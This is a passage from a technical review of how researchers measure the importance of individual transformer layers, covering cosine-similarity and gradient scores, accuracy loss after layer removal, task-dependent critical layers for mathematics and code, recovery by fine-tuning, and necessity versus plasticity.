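Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 0.5), making it (10, 0.5). The cosine similarity is 10/10.012, or 0.9988, which gives a cosine score of about 0.001. The relative magnitude is 0.05. For a small addition at right angles to the stream, the cosine score is roughly half the square of the relative magnitude, so small changes get a much lower cosine score than relative magnitude. A layer can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 while adding a vector a third as long as the stream. Even so, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers with similarities above 0.95 as "idle".

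The two scores differ most for a layer that only lengthens the stream vector. If a layer adds (10, 0) to (10, 0), its cosine score is 0 and its relative magnitude is 0.5. Such a layer still has an effect. Later layers normalise their input, so the next layer receives the same vector it would have received without this one, but whatever it adds is half as large relative to the stream.

The absolute size of the vector a layer adds would be a misleading score because the residual stream grows with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, *PDTrim* (2025) reports a stream length of 14 after layer 0 and 620 after layer 27, the last layer. An addition of length 30 is about twice as long as the first stream and a twentieth as long as the second. *PDTrim* prefers the cosine score because it does not depend on length, and it did best among the similarity measures tested. However, the same addition turns a long stream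 less than a short one, so cosine scores would still tend to fall with depth even if every layer added a vector of the same length.

The size of a layer's change to the residual stream is also a weak predictor of its importance when used alone. In a Falcon model, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.27 between this size and the damage from disabling the layer's components. *SimDiff* (2026) combines size with the cosine score.

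### Gradient estimates

A gradient describes how the loss would respond to a small change, so it takes into account what later layers do with a layer's output. Bypassing layer l subtracts f_l from the stream. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream that leaves the layer, the first-order Taylor estimate of the change in loss is

ΔL ≈ −g · f_l

In the example, suppose the loss falls by 2 for every unit added to the second coordinate, so that g = (0, −2). The estimated rise in the loss is then −(0 × 0 + (−2) × 0.5) = 1. This is a large rise, and neither of the size-based scores indicated it.

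Like the estimates of Jansen and colleagues, this one is accurate only for small changes, so it can be badly wrong when the layer's addition is large.

*GradMAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different gradient score, the squared length of the gradient with respect to all of a layer's weights, averaged over sample texts. One forward and one backward pass per text give the score for every layer, and the paper reports pruning about four times faster on average than with earlier methods. To justify the score, it derives an upper limit on the damage from removing a layer, of the form C_l × s_l, where s_l is the score. But C_l also differs between layers, because it depends on how large the layer's output can get and on how that output responds to the layer's weights. The limit therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ranking layers by s_l also ranks them by the worst damage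 their removal could do, and the evidence for the score is how well the pruned models perform. As Abbes and colleagues point out, the size of a gradient and the effect of a removal are different properties of the loss, and they agree only in special cases.

The score that takes the least computation is the sum of the absolute values of a layer's weights. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) reports that it requires no passes through the model, but it contains no information about what the layer does when the model processes text.

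### How a decisive layer can have a low cosine score

The layer that added (0, 0.5) to (10, 0) had a cosine score of about 0.001. A later layer may use only the second coordinate and multiply it by 100, so it produces 50 if the earlier layer is present and 0 if it is missing.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct inputs with correct answers, and any positive number ε, however small, there is a decoder-only transformer that answers every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of ε. Removing that layer makes the transformer answer every input wrongly.

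The proof constructs such a model. A simple version has three layers and three coordinates. Its output head picks answer 1, which is correct, if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and answer 2 otherwise.

| | Full model | Layer 1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 0 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 1 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
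| Layer 2 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | 1 (correct) | 2 (wrong) |

Layer 1 has a cosine score of 0.00005, and the other two have scores of about 0.99. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes layer 1's score arbitrarily small. The construction requires a later layer to amplify the small change, as layer 2 does here. It also requires some coordinates, here the third, to be irrelevant to the answer, so that other layers can get high scores by making large changes there.

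To find out how often this happens in trained networks, rather than the purpose-built one in the theorem, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three 32-layer models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They didn't test the first two or last two layers of each model. A higher cosine score should mean a larger fall in accuracy, so if the score were a perfect linear guide, its correlation with the change in accuracy would be −1. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, which means the score accounted for about 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variation.

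OLMo also has a layer much like the one in the theorem. Layer 16 (counting from 1, as in the study's plots) has a very low cosine score. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average over the ten datasets, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to chance level.

The correlations are weak partly because they leave out the four outer layers, which are clearly important by either measure and would have raised them. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score gave the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This is less bad than it sounds, because random guessing among 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 per cent of cases, and many middle layers matter so little that their exact order is partly noise. The rate of substantial errors, 53.6 per cent, is more informative. The score can pick out the outer layers, but it is a poor guide to the middle ones, which are the layers a developer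 has to choose between.

### Measuring relevance by lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose going back to removal, with a score that allows for guessing. If A is the accuracy of the full model, A_l its accuracy without layer l, and r the accuracy of random guessing, then

relevance = 1 − max(A_l − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80 to 47.5 per cent on a test with four possible answers, the margin over chance falls from 55 points to 22.5, so the layer's relevance is 1 − 22.5/55, or 0.59. Without the correction for guessing, the relevance would be 32.5/80, or 0.41. A relevance of 1 means the model does no better than chance once the layer is removed, and a negative value means it does better without the layer.

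This measures necessity, so it saves no computation. It is also unstable when the full model's accuracy is close to chance. If accuracy falls from 30 to 28 per cent on the same kind of test, the relevance is 0.4, although the 2-point difference could easily be noise.

Hinostroza and colleagues used the new score to repeat two earlier studies. The first, He and colleagues' *What Matters in Transformers* (2024), plotted cosine scores for several datasets and concluded that roughly the same layers are unimportant for every task. The cosine scores of Mistral and OLMo showed the same pattern, but lost accuracy did not. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, and by about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25 per cent on MathInstruct and lowered it by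 about 6 per cent on CodeAlpaca. The apparent agreement between tasks was therefore largely a result of using the cosine score. How much a layer changes the stream's direction depends little on the kind of text, but how later layers use that change can depend on it a great deal.

The second was the experiment in which Gromov and colleagues found that models lose reasoning ability as soon as layers are removed. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose which layers to remove by how much accuracy the model lost without them, Llama 3 8B still scored over 75 per cent on HellaSwag without 22 per cent of its layers. It also lost little accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems after two removals. Some of the improvement came from reassessing the layers after every removal, whereas Gromov and colleagues removed a single block. Recalculating the cosine score after every removal also made the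 fall on HellaSwag less abrupt. Still, the result weakens the claim that such tasks need every layer.

Reassessing the layers after each removal matters much more when they are ranked by lost accuracy than when they are ranked by cosine score. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight least relevant layers at once, Mistral scored 22 per cent on MathInstruct, compared with 44 per cent when they chose the eight one by one. Removing a layer changes the residual stream only from that point on, so the cosine scores of earlier layers stay the same. How much the model needs those earlier layers can still change, because it depends on which later layers remain to use their output.

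### Two scores that choose different layers

Two reasonable scores can lead to completely different choices of which layers to remove. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* compares the cosine score with an error ratio in Llama-2-7B. To measure the ratio, the researchers added a little noise to the embeddings and tracked the resulting error in the stream. They divided the error's length by the stream's length and squared the result, then divided the value after each layer by the value before it. A bypassed layer would have a ratio of exactly 1, so they removed the layers with ratios closest to 1. However, a layer with a ratio of 1 can still change the stream if it leaves the relative size of the error the same.

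The researchers used each score to select eight of the 32 layers, and the two sets had no layer in common. They also tried an equal blend of the two scores. Accuracy is the average over HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, WinoGrande and PIQA.

| Score used | Layers removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | none | 5.5 | 72.3% |
| Cosine score | 21, 23–29 | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| Error ratio | 7, 9–14, 30 | 16.2 | 58.3% |
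| Blend | 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | 14.2 | 60.0% |

Removing mostly middle layers preserved next-token prediction much better than removing deep layers, which preserved slightly more accuracy. With 300 questions per test, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The accuracy gap was wider with four layers removed. Choosing layers by the cosine score kept 68.2 per cent accuracy and choosing them by the error ratio kept 65.1 per cent, with almost equal perplexity. This fits Gromov and colleagues' finding that models can answer multiple-choice questions without many of their deep layers.

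Neither score was better in every model. With four layers removed from Mistral-7B, the cosine score gave lower perplexity (8.2 against 9.0) and higher accuracy, while in Qwen3.5-2B the error ratio gave lower perplexity (33.4 against 46.2). The error ratio also predicted the damage from removing single layers moderately well in Llama-2-7B, with a correlation of 0.46, but hardly at all in Mistral-7B, where the size of the layer's change relative to the stream was the better predictor. The cosine score was not a significant predictor in either model. A low rank on one of these scores is therefore weak evidence that a particular layer is unimportant.

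### Measuring the change at the output

One remedy is to adjust the cosine score for what later layers do to a layer's change. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix for each layer, called a Jacobian lens, that describes how a small change in the stream at that depth alters the final stream on average. The method multiplies the vectors entering and leaving the layer by this matrix before calculating the cosine score. In the running example, a matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 leaves (10, 0) unchanged and turns (10, 0.5) into (10, 50), which raises the score from 0.001 to 0.80.

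The table gives average accuracy over as many as 18 tasks, with eight layers removed from each model.

| Model | Intact | Ordinary cosine score | Cosine score at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 38.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 31.3% | 50.6% |

The gain was largest in Gemma, where the ordinary score classed some of the middle layers, roughly 20 to 28, as redundant even though removing one of them could multiply perplexity by as much as 20. Using the lens to measure only the size of a layer's addition at the output, without the angle, gave lower accuracy than the ordinary cosine score in all three models. The new score still needs only one pass of sample text once the lens is fitted.

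*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) found that measuring changes in a model's output helps in choosing which layer to remove. In Qwen3-8B, a measure of similarity between the layers' internal representations selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent. Garcia then swapped the weights of pairs of layers to find the swap that changed the model's predictions least. This test selected layer 17, and removing it raised perplexity by only 2.5 per cent.

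### When a cheap score is good enough

The strongest argument for the cosine score is its speed. Hinostroza and colleagues needed about 9 minutes on average to remove a quarter of the layers of Llama 3 8B on one GPU with the cosine score, and 4.6 hours with lost accuracy. They estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model by lost accuracy would take between one and eight and a half days on two faster GPUs, depending on the dataset. Gradient scores can also be slow in practice. A Taylor score took 10.4 hours in the same comparison, although it should need far fewer passes than repeated removal.

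The cosine score also works well when a developer doesn't know what the smaller model will be used for. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B using three kinds of sample data, then averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. The intact model scored 70.0 per cent.

| Data used to choose the layers | Cosine score | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training questions | 59.5% | 67.5% |
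| One mixture of training questions from all eight | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| General web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |

Lost accuracy was a better guide than the cosine score when the sample resembled the test, but a much worse one when it did not. The cosine score is insensitive to the task, which made it misleading in the study by He and colleagues. Here that insensitivity is an advantage, because the choice of sample hardly affects the result.

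Healing reduces the benefit of using a score that takes more computation, at least when few layers are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B and then healed it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 60.5 when they chose the layers by lost accuracy, which takes more computation, and 59.6 when they used the cosine score. Healing did not make up for choosing layers at random, since models that had lost random layers scored 34.6 per cent on MMLU after healing, compared with 58.8 per cent for models whose layers were chosen by the cosine score. With half the layers removed, a large gap between the two scores remained after healing, with 42.2 for lost accuracy and 31.2 for cosine on the chance-adjusted scale.

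## How the pattern changes with the task and the way answers are scored

Most of the tests described so far require a model to pick out the right answer, which it can often still do after losing many deep layers. Removing layers usually hurts performance much more when the model has to write out a solution. But the tasks that call for written solutions are also harder, and researchers score them differently. Separating these two effects requires experiments that vary one and keep the other fixed.

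### The same questions, scored in two ways

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each resulting model on the same MMLU questions, scored in three ways. Two were forms of likelihood scoring, one using the probabilities of the answer options and the other the probability of each answer as a continuation of the text. The third was generation scoring.

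Under both forms of likelihood scoring, only removing layers near the input did much harm. Under generation scoring, removing a middle or deep layer also reduced accuracy substantially. The questions and the damaged models were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring.

Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text need the whole depth of the network, but models with layers removed may simply fail to state an answer more often. Likelihood scoring always produces a choice, so even a badly damaged model scores at about chance level. Under generation scoring, the model writes its answer and can score 0 because it may never name an option. Suppose that removing a layer leaves a model's knowledge intact but makes it omit the option on half of the questions. If it scored 68 per cent under both methods before, it now scores 34 per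 cent under generation scoring and still 68 per cent under likelihood scoring. The loss matters to anyone who uses the model, but it does not show that the missing layer did any reasoning.

### Retrieval, knowledge and mathematics

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. The table shows, for each task, the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from removing a single layer. In key-value retrieval, the model must find the value that belongs to a given key. MathQA contains multiple-choice mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that the model solves in writing.

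| Test | Scoring | Largest fall | Layers that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | likelihood | 80 points | the first few |
| HellaSwag | likelihood | 30 points | early |
| MathQA | likelihood | 6 points | early, with smaller losses into the middle |
| GSM8K | generation | 60 points or more | early and middle |

Retrieval was almost perfect as long as the first few layers were present, although the much older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy when layer 8 or layer 10 was missing. Giving Llama-3.1-8B relevant facts along with the OpenBookQA questions reduced the damage from removing almost any layer, especially a middle or deep one.

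Removing the middle layers did much more harm on GSM8K than on MathQA, though both test mathematics. If mathematics itself depended heavily on those layers, MathQA scores should have fallen further, unless the model was barely above chance on that test to begin with. The contrast between GSM8K and the other three tests could therefore come from the scoring as much as from the task.

In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points in the worst cases, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layer 35 is the last layer, and disabling a single attention head in it lowered accuracy by about 60 points in some cases. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. That partly fits Qwen3-8B, but in Llama-3.1-8B the shallow and middle layers mattered most. Both models have layers beyond the first few that are critical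 for written mathematics, but at different depths.

### Mathematics and factual recall

Having the model write its answers in every case gives a cleaner test of the task's influence. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They bypassed one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero, then had the models answer 1,000 problems from GSM8K, all 500 problems from the harder MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

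Removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60 to 80 per cent. On the trivia questions, the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent, and no layer stood out. These figures presumably exclude the layers nearest the input, because Qwen could not write coherent text without layer 1, and Llama could not without its first two layers.

The damaged models often wrote fluently even when they made mistakes. One problem asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. The answer is 300 minutes, or 5 hours. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400. Llama without layer 15 also set up the problem correctly, but calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

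Part of the gap between mathematics and trivia may still come from how the answers were scored. Nepal and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if an accepted name appeared anywhere in the response, whereas a mathematics problem needed the right final number. Length may also contribute, because trivia answers can be much shorter. But some of the models were told to think step by step before answering trivia questions, and they had no critical layers for trivia either. This makes length less likely to be the whole explanation, although a longer response also has more chances to include an accepted name.

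The critical layers differ in which sublayers matter. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both the attention and the feed-forward sublayer contributed to the damage from removing the layer. In layer 18 of Llama, removing the feed-forward sublayer did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did very little.

To explore why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues clustered the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by their vectors after layer 0, and again after each later layer. Agreement with the first clustering fell most sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. Agreement hardly changed with a prompt of trivia questions. The researchers suggest that the critical layers combine information from different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, but acknowledge that this evidence is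 weak. They used one prompt for each task, and a range of six layers out of 28 would include any particular layer about one time in five by chance.

### The same critical layers after post-training

Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and a distilled version, which was trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four versions, at all five MATH500 difficulty levels, and in the test's different branches of mathematics.

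Pre-training therefore seems to determine which layers these models are most vulnerable to losing, and later training improves their accuracy without changing which layers those are. This finding covers only whether a layer is necessary, not its plasticity or contribution.

Song and colleagues, by contrast, describe distillation as spreading reasoning ability more evenly across the layers, but their measurements give this only limited support. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In both models, the most damaging removals of a single layer lowered GSM8K accuracy by 60 points or more. The distilled model started from a higher score and was slightly more robust to losing deep layers, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones. These results are closer to those of Nepal and colleagues than Song and colleagues' description suggests.

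Song and colleagues also swapped matrices between the same layers of the two models, choosing the matrix through which a layer's attention writes to the residual stream. Putting ordinary Llama's matrix into a single layer of the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and changed it little in the later ones. When they replaced the matrices in one layer after another, keeping the earlier changes, accuracy fell by as much as 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached that of ordinary Llama. Putting the distilled model's matrices into ordinary Llama steadily raised its accuracy.

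These exchanges suggest that distillation's changes to the early and middle layers matter more than its changes to the late ones. But the exchanges cover only one matrix per layer and leave out the much larger feed-forward network. Part of the 40-point fall could also come from a mismatch between original and distilled layers, which had not been used together before.

### Mathematics, code and summaries

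*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, from the same research group as the study by Nepal and colleagues, extends the comparison to other kinds of writing. The researchers removed single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on GSM8K, XSum and HumanEval+, which asks for short computer programs.

Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+. These layers differed between the three models, and sometimes between the two tests. Summaries remained good except when removing a layer made the model's text generally repetitive. Hinostroza and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the task in OLMo and Mistral.

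Repetitive or rambling text does not explain the drops in mathematics and code scores. Qwen and Llama still wrote normally after removals near the layers whose loss lowered scores most. Without layer 24, Mistral often rambled after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop sharply.

Removing a layer sometimes caused very specific errors in code. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen left many more brackets unbalanced. Removing that layer also ruined its arithmetic, so the layer cannot serve only arithmetic.

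A model can also lose its ability to summarise while it remains good at mathematics. When the researchers removed the last two layers of Llama and healed the model, it kept 87 per cent of its score on GSM8K but only 4 per cent of its score on XSum. After the same removal, Qwen kept 95 per cent on GSM8K and 93 per cent on XSum. Removing single middle layers from Llama produces the reverse pattern, so this pair of tasks is a candidate for a double dissociation.

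### How much fine-tuning recovers

To test whether retraining can restore the lost ability, the same researchers removed about a quarter of each model's layers and trained the rest on answers the intact model had written ("self-generated responses"). After training on answers to general questions, Llama recovered 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tests that require writing.

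In another experiment, they trained all the weights of the damaged models on the training problems of GSM8K itself, using eight answers from the intact model for each problem. This should have given the models an unusually good chance of recovering. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

| Model | Intact | Layers removed, no training | Best after training on GSM8K | Best with any method tried |
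|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% | 28.5% |

The last column shows that training on GSM8K did not always give the best results. Llama did better after QLoRA on answers to general questions. Mistral did better after similar general training followed by reinforcement learning, although it had lost seven layers in that experiment and eight in the GSM8K one. One problem for Mistral was that its training answers came from the intact model, which was correct only 43 per cent of the time. The intact Qwen and Llama models were correct 94 and 86 per cent of the time, so wrong training answers cannot explain most of their shortfall.

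More training data improved some scores but lowered others. After training on a million self-generated responses, about ten times the usual amount, Qwen recovered 54 per cent of its GSM8K score, up from 33 per cent. But its scores on a second programming test and on XSum fell, and its average over four writing tests rose only from 46.8 to 48.0 per cent.

Minitron's developers made it by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then training it on about 94 billion tokens, the largest retraining effort in the comparison. After the researchers fine-tuned it further, it solved 23.9 per cent of GSM8K. Minitron's developers reported better results after several more stages of training, which the public version lacks. These experiments show that full recovery, if it is possible, takes far more training than the short healing run that suffices for MMLU.

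### Attention in a hybrid model

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* compares tasks in Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer moves information between tokens in two parallel ways, through attention and through a state-space component that carries a running summary along the text. The researchers disabled attention in a third of the layers at a time and left everything else in place.

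| Attention disabled in | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| no layers | 56.8% | 51.2% | 40% |
| the first third | 27.8% | 44.2% | 4% |
| the middle third | 44.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| the last third | 55.3% | 49.2% | 26% |

With attention disabled in the middle third of its layers, the model solved none of the 50 GSM8K problems but kept 60 per cent of its margin over chance on MMLU. The paper concludes that attention in the middle layers is critical for mathematical reasoning in particular. The comparison with the first third does not support this, because the difference between 0 and 4 per cent on GSM8K is only two problems. The state-space component provides better evidence. Disabling it in the middle third reduced MMLU to 45.4 per cent, almost the same as disabling attention there, but left GSM8K at 28 per cent.

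The MMLU and HellaSwag columns also show that the pattern depends on the task, even among multiple-choice tests. Without attention in the first third of the layers, the model kept about 9 per cent of its margin over random guessing on MMLU and 73 per cent on HellaSwag. Without attention in the middle third, it kept about 60 per cent on both. Each test had about 2,000 questions, so sampling error cannot explain a contrast this large. Whether the contrast holds in larger models or in ordinary transformers is unknown.

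### Removals that improve a score

If layers matter differently for different tasks, removing a layer might even improve performance on one task. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched for such layers with a method called TALE. Like SLEB, TALE removes one layer at a time and retests the remaining layers after each removal, but it chooses the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on sample questions from the task. The table gives the best results for Llama-3.1-8B under generation scoring. GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with more than five premises.

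| Test | Layers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 18, 19, 20, 28, 31 | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| MMLU | 20 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 2 | 39.0% | 59.0% |

Deleting an early layer raised the score by 20 points, but the layer was probably not interfering with the model's ability to do mathematics. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the intact model scored 60.7 per cent on GSM8K-Hard, and no removal improved on that. Deleting layer 2 therefore helped about as much as adding the examples. Naim and colleagues also cut off every solution after 200 tokens, although they had asked for complete reasoning with the final answer at the end, so a removal could raise the score just by making the solutions shorter. The paper does not report how long the answers were.

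The results for Lucie 7B are clearer evidence that some of the gains come from the form of the answer. The model scored 13 per cent on MMLU when intact and 54 per cent with eight layers removed. The intact model's score is well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a valid option in the one token it was allowed.

In *TAPIOCA*, a follow-up study by the same group, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) found that removing layers helps mainly with unfamiliar material. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict values of the function ax + b from examples, with a and b between −1 and 1. No removal improved its predictions in that range. When they let a and b vary between −2 and 2, removing layers reduced the average squared error from 0.041 to 0.034, but the smaller model's error in the original range was about 1,500 times as large as the full model's. The removed layers thus made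 predictions precise on familiar inputs and somewhat less accurate on others.

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on mathematics. Removing layers never improved either model's score on MATH500 (87.5 and 94.0 per cent, respectively). On the mathematics questions in MMLU, it raised Llama's score from 36.7 to 44.1 per cent and GPT-OSS's from 47.0 to 54.0 per cent. Sharma and colleagues explain such gains by arguing that unfamiliar inputs give the vectors in the residual stream unusual lengths and distances from one another, that some layers amplify this distortion, and that removing those layers brings the vectors closer to the pattern that familiar inputs produce.

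Both sets of questions are about mathematics, however, so the models may have been unfamiliar only with the multiple-choice form. The rule that removing layers never helps on a task the model was trained for also has exceptions. After fine-tuning Llama on three tasks, Naim and colleagues could still raise its score on each by 0.6 to 1.7 points by removing layers.

### Are long answers simply more fragile?

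Many of these results have a possible explanation that involves no special layers for reasoning. A written solution consists of many tokens, and one mistake can spoil it. If each token survives the damage with probability p, independently of the others, and any error is fatal, then an answer of n tokens survives with probability

p^n

Suppose that after one layer is removed, each token has an independent probability p = 0.99 of being correct. A one-token answer is then correct 99 per cent of the time and a 200-token answer 13 per cent of the time. If removing a different layer leaves p = 0.999, the 200-token answer is correct 82 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice test would barely show the difference between the two layers, while a test with long answers would make the first look critical and the second dispensable.

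This explanation predicts that scoring generated answers will show losses at depths where scoring likelihoods shows none, as Song and colleagues observed on MMLU. It could also explain why accuracy falls more on mathematics than on trivia, and why disabling two components of Falcon-H1 had similar effects on MMLU but different effects on GSM8K. A sharp fall at one layer is compatible with it, because a small difference in damage per token becomes a large difference in accuracy. So is the robustness of summaries, because an XSum summary is usually a single sentence and the usual score measures how many words it shares with a reference, so one wrong word lowers the score only slightly.

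Reasoning models normally improve when they can write for longer before answering. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even very few layers could destroy this benefit, while scores on knowledge tests stayed stable. The damaged models repeated themselves in loops, explored fewer approaches and checked their own work less. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples restored little of what they had lost. The loss of this benefit is what we would expect if errors accumulate over longer answers, though reduced self-checking would also make each error harder to undo.

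The most direct test is to ask for a single token. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* describes such a test, in which Qwen-2.5-7B answered 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, once by predicting the digit immediately and once by writing freely.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | One token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
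| Seven layers removed, then healed | 74% | 59% |

The removal lowered accuracy from 96 to 37 per cent on one-token answers, where errors cannot accumulate from token to token. Accuracy on written answers fell from 80 to 22 per cent. The intact model's written accuracy was 83 per cent of its one-token accuracy, and if that ratio had stayed the same after the removal, written accuracy would have been about 31 per cent. Roughly 49 of the 58 points lost in writing therefore correspond to arithmetic that the model could no longer do at all, and the other 9 to writing having become more prone to error.

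A second one-token test supports the same conclusion. The model had to supply the missing closing bracket in 200 expressions, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 40 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among the three kinds of bracket. Healing raised it only to 49.5 per cent. These tests used a model with seven layers removed, but removing single layers from the middle of Llama also lowered its accuracy on one-token arithmetic, at about the same depths where it lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

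Several other findings are hard to explain by answer length. The distilled models that Nepal and colleagues tested write much longer reasoning than ordinary models. At p = 0.999, a 4,000-token answer would avoid a fatal error only 2 per cent of the time, so removing almost any layer should have ruined these models. But they depended on the same few layers as the other versions. This rules out at least the simple form of the explanation, in which every error is fatal, since a model that reasons at length can notice and correct some of its mistakes. Accumulating errors also cannot explain why Llama without its last two layers could no longer write one-sentence summaries but kept most of its mathematical ability, or why retrieval collapsed under likelihood scoring when early layers were missing.

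Errors may accumulate with each step of a calculation rather than with each token. The healed Qwen model kept 77 per cent of its one-token accuracy in arithmetic. If a problem needs four such calculations, the model would keep about 35 per cent of its accuracy on the whole problem, which is close to the 33 per cent of its GSM8K score that it kept.

The agreement may be a coincidence, because arithmetic errors are not the main problem. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong answers from the intact model and 100 from the healed one. Errors of logic made up 67 per cent of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 per cent of the healed model's, while pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23 per cent. But the healed model got 71 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 11 per cent for the intact one. As a share of all problems, errors of logic therefore rose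 from about 7 to 47 per cent, and arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16 per cent. About two thirds of the additional failures were errors of logic. The one-token tests do not cover errors of this kind, though many of them could still result from accumulated small mistakes.

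## Which layers change most during fine-tuning

Removing layers shows how necessary they are. Researchers measure their plasticity by fine-tuning the whole model, or adding LoRA to every layer, and comparing the weights before and after. The best evidence on how necessity and plasticity are related comes from Abbes and colleagues, who measured both in the same models.

### Comparing the two rankings

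For each task, Abbes and colleagues measured necessity as the rise in loss when a layer was bypassed. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA and took the plasticity of layer l to be the Frobenius norm of ΔW_l, the addition that LoRA had learned for it:

P_l = ‖ΔW_l‖_F = √(sum of the squares of all entries of ΔW_l)

If the addition has entries of 3 and 4 and zeros everywhere else, its norm is 5.

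Necessity and plasticity have different units, so the researchers compared only the order in which they rank the layers. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n layers without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Here is an invented model with five layers:

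| Layer | Necessity | Rank | Plasticity | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |

The squares add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. If bypassing layer 0 raised the loss by 50 instead of 5, ρ would be the same, because the layer would still rank first.

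Abbes and colleagues averaged this correlation over ten tasks, including programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense, and called the average necessity–plasticity alignment.

### Early layers are necessary, late layers are plastic

The table shows each model's average correlation and the results of two checks, one leaving out layer 0 and the other fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA.

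| Model | Correlation | Without layer 0 | Full fine-tuning |
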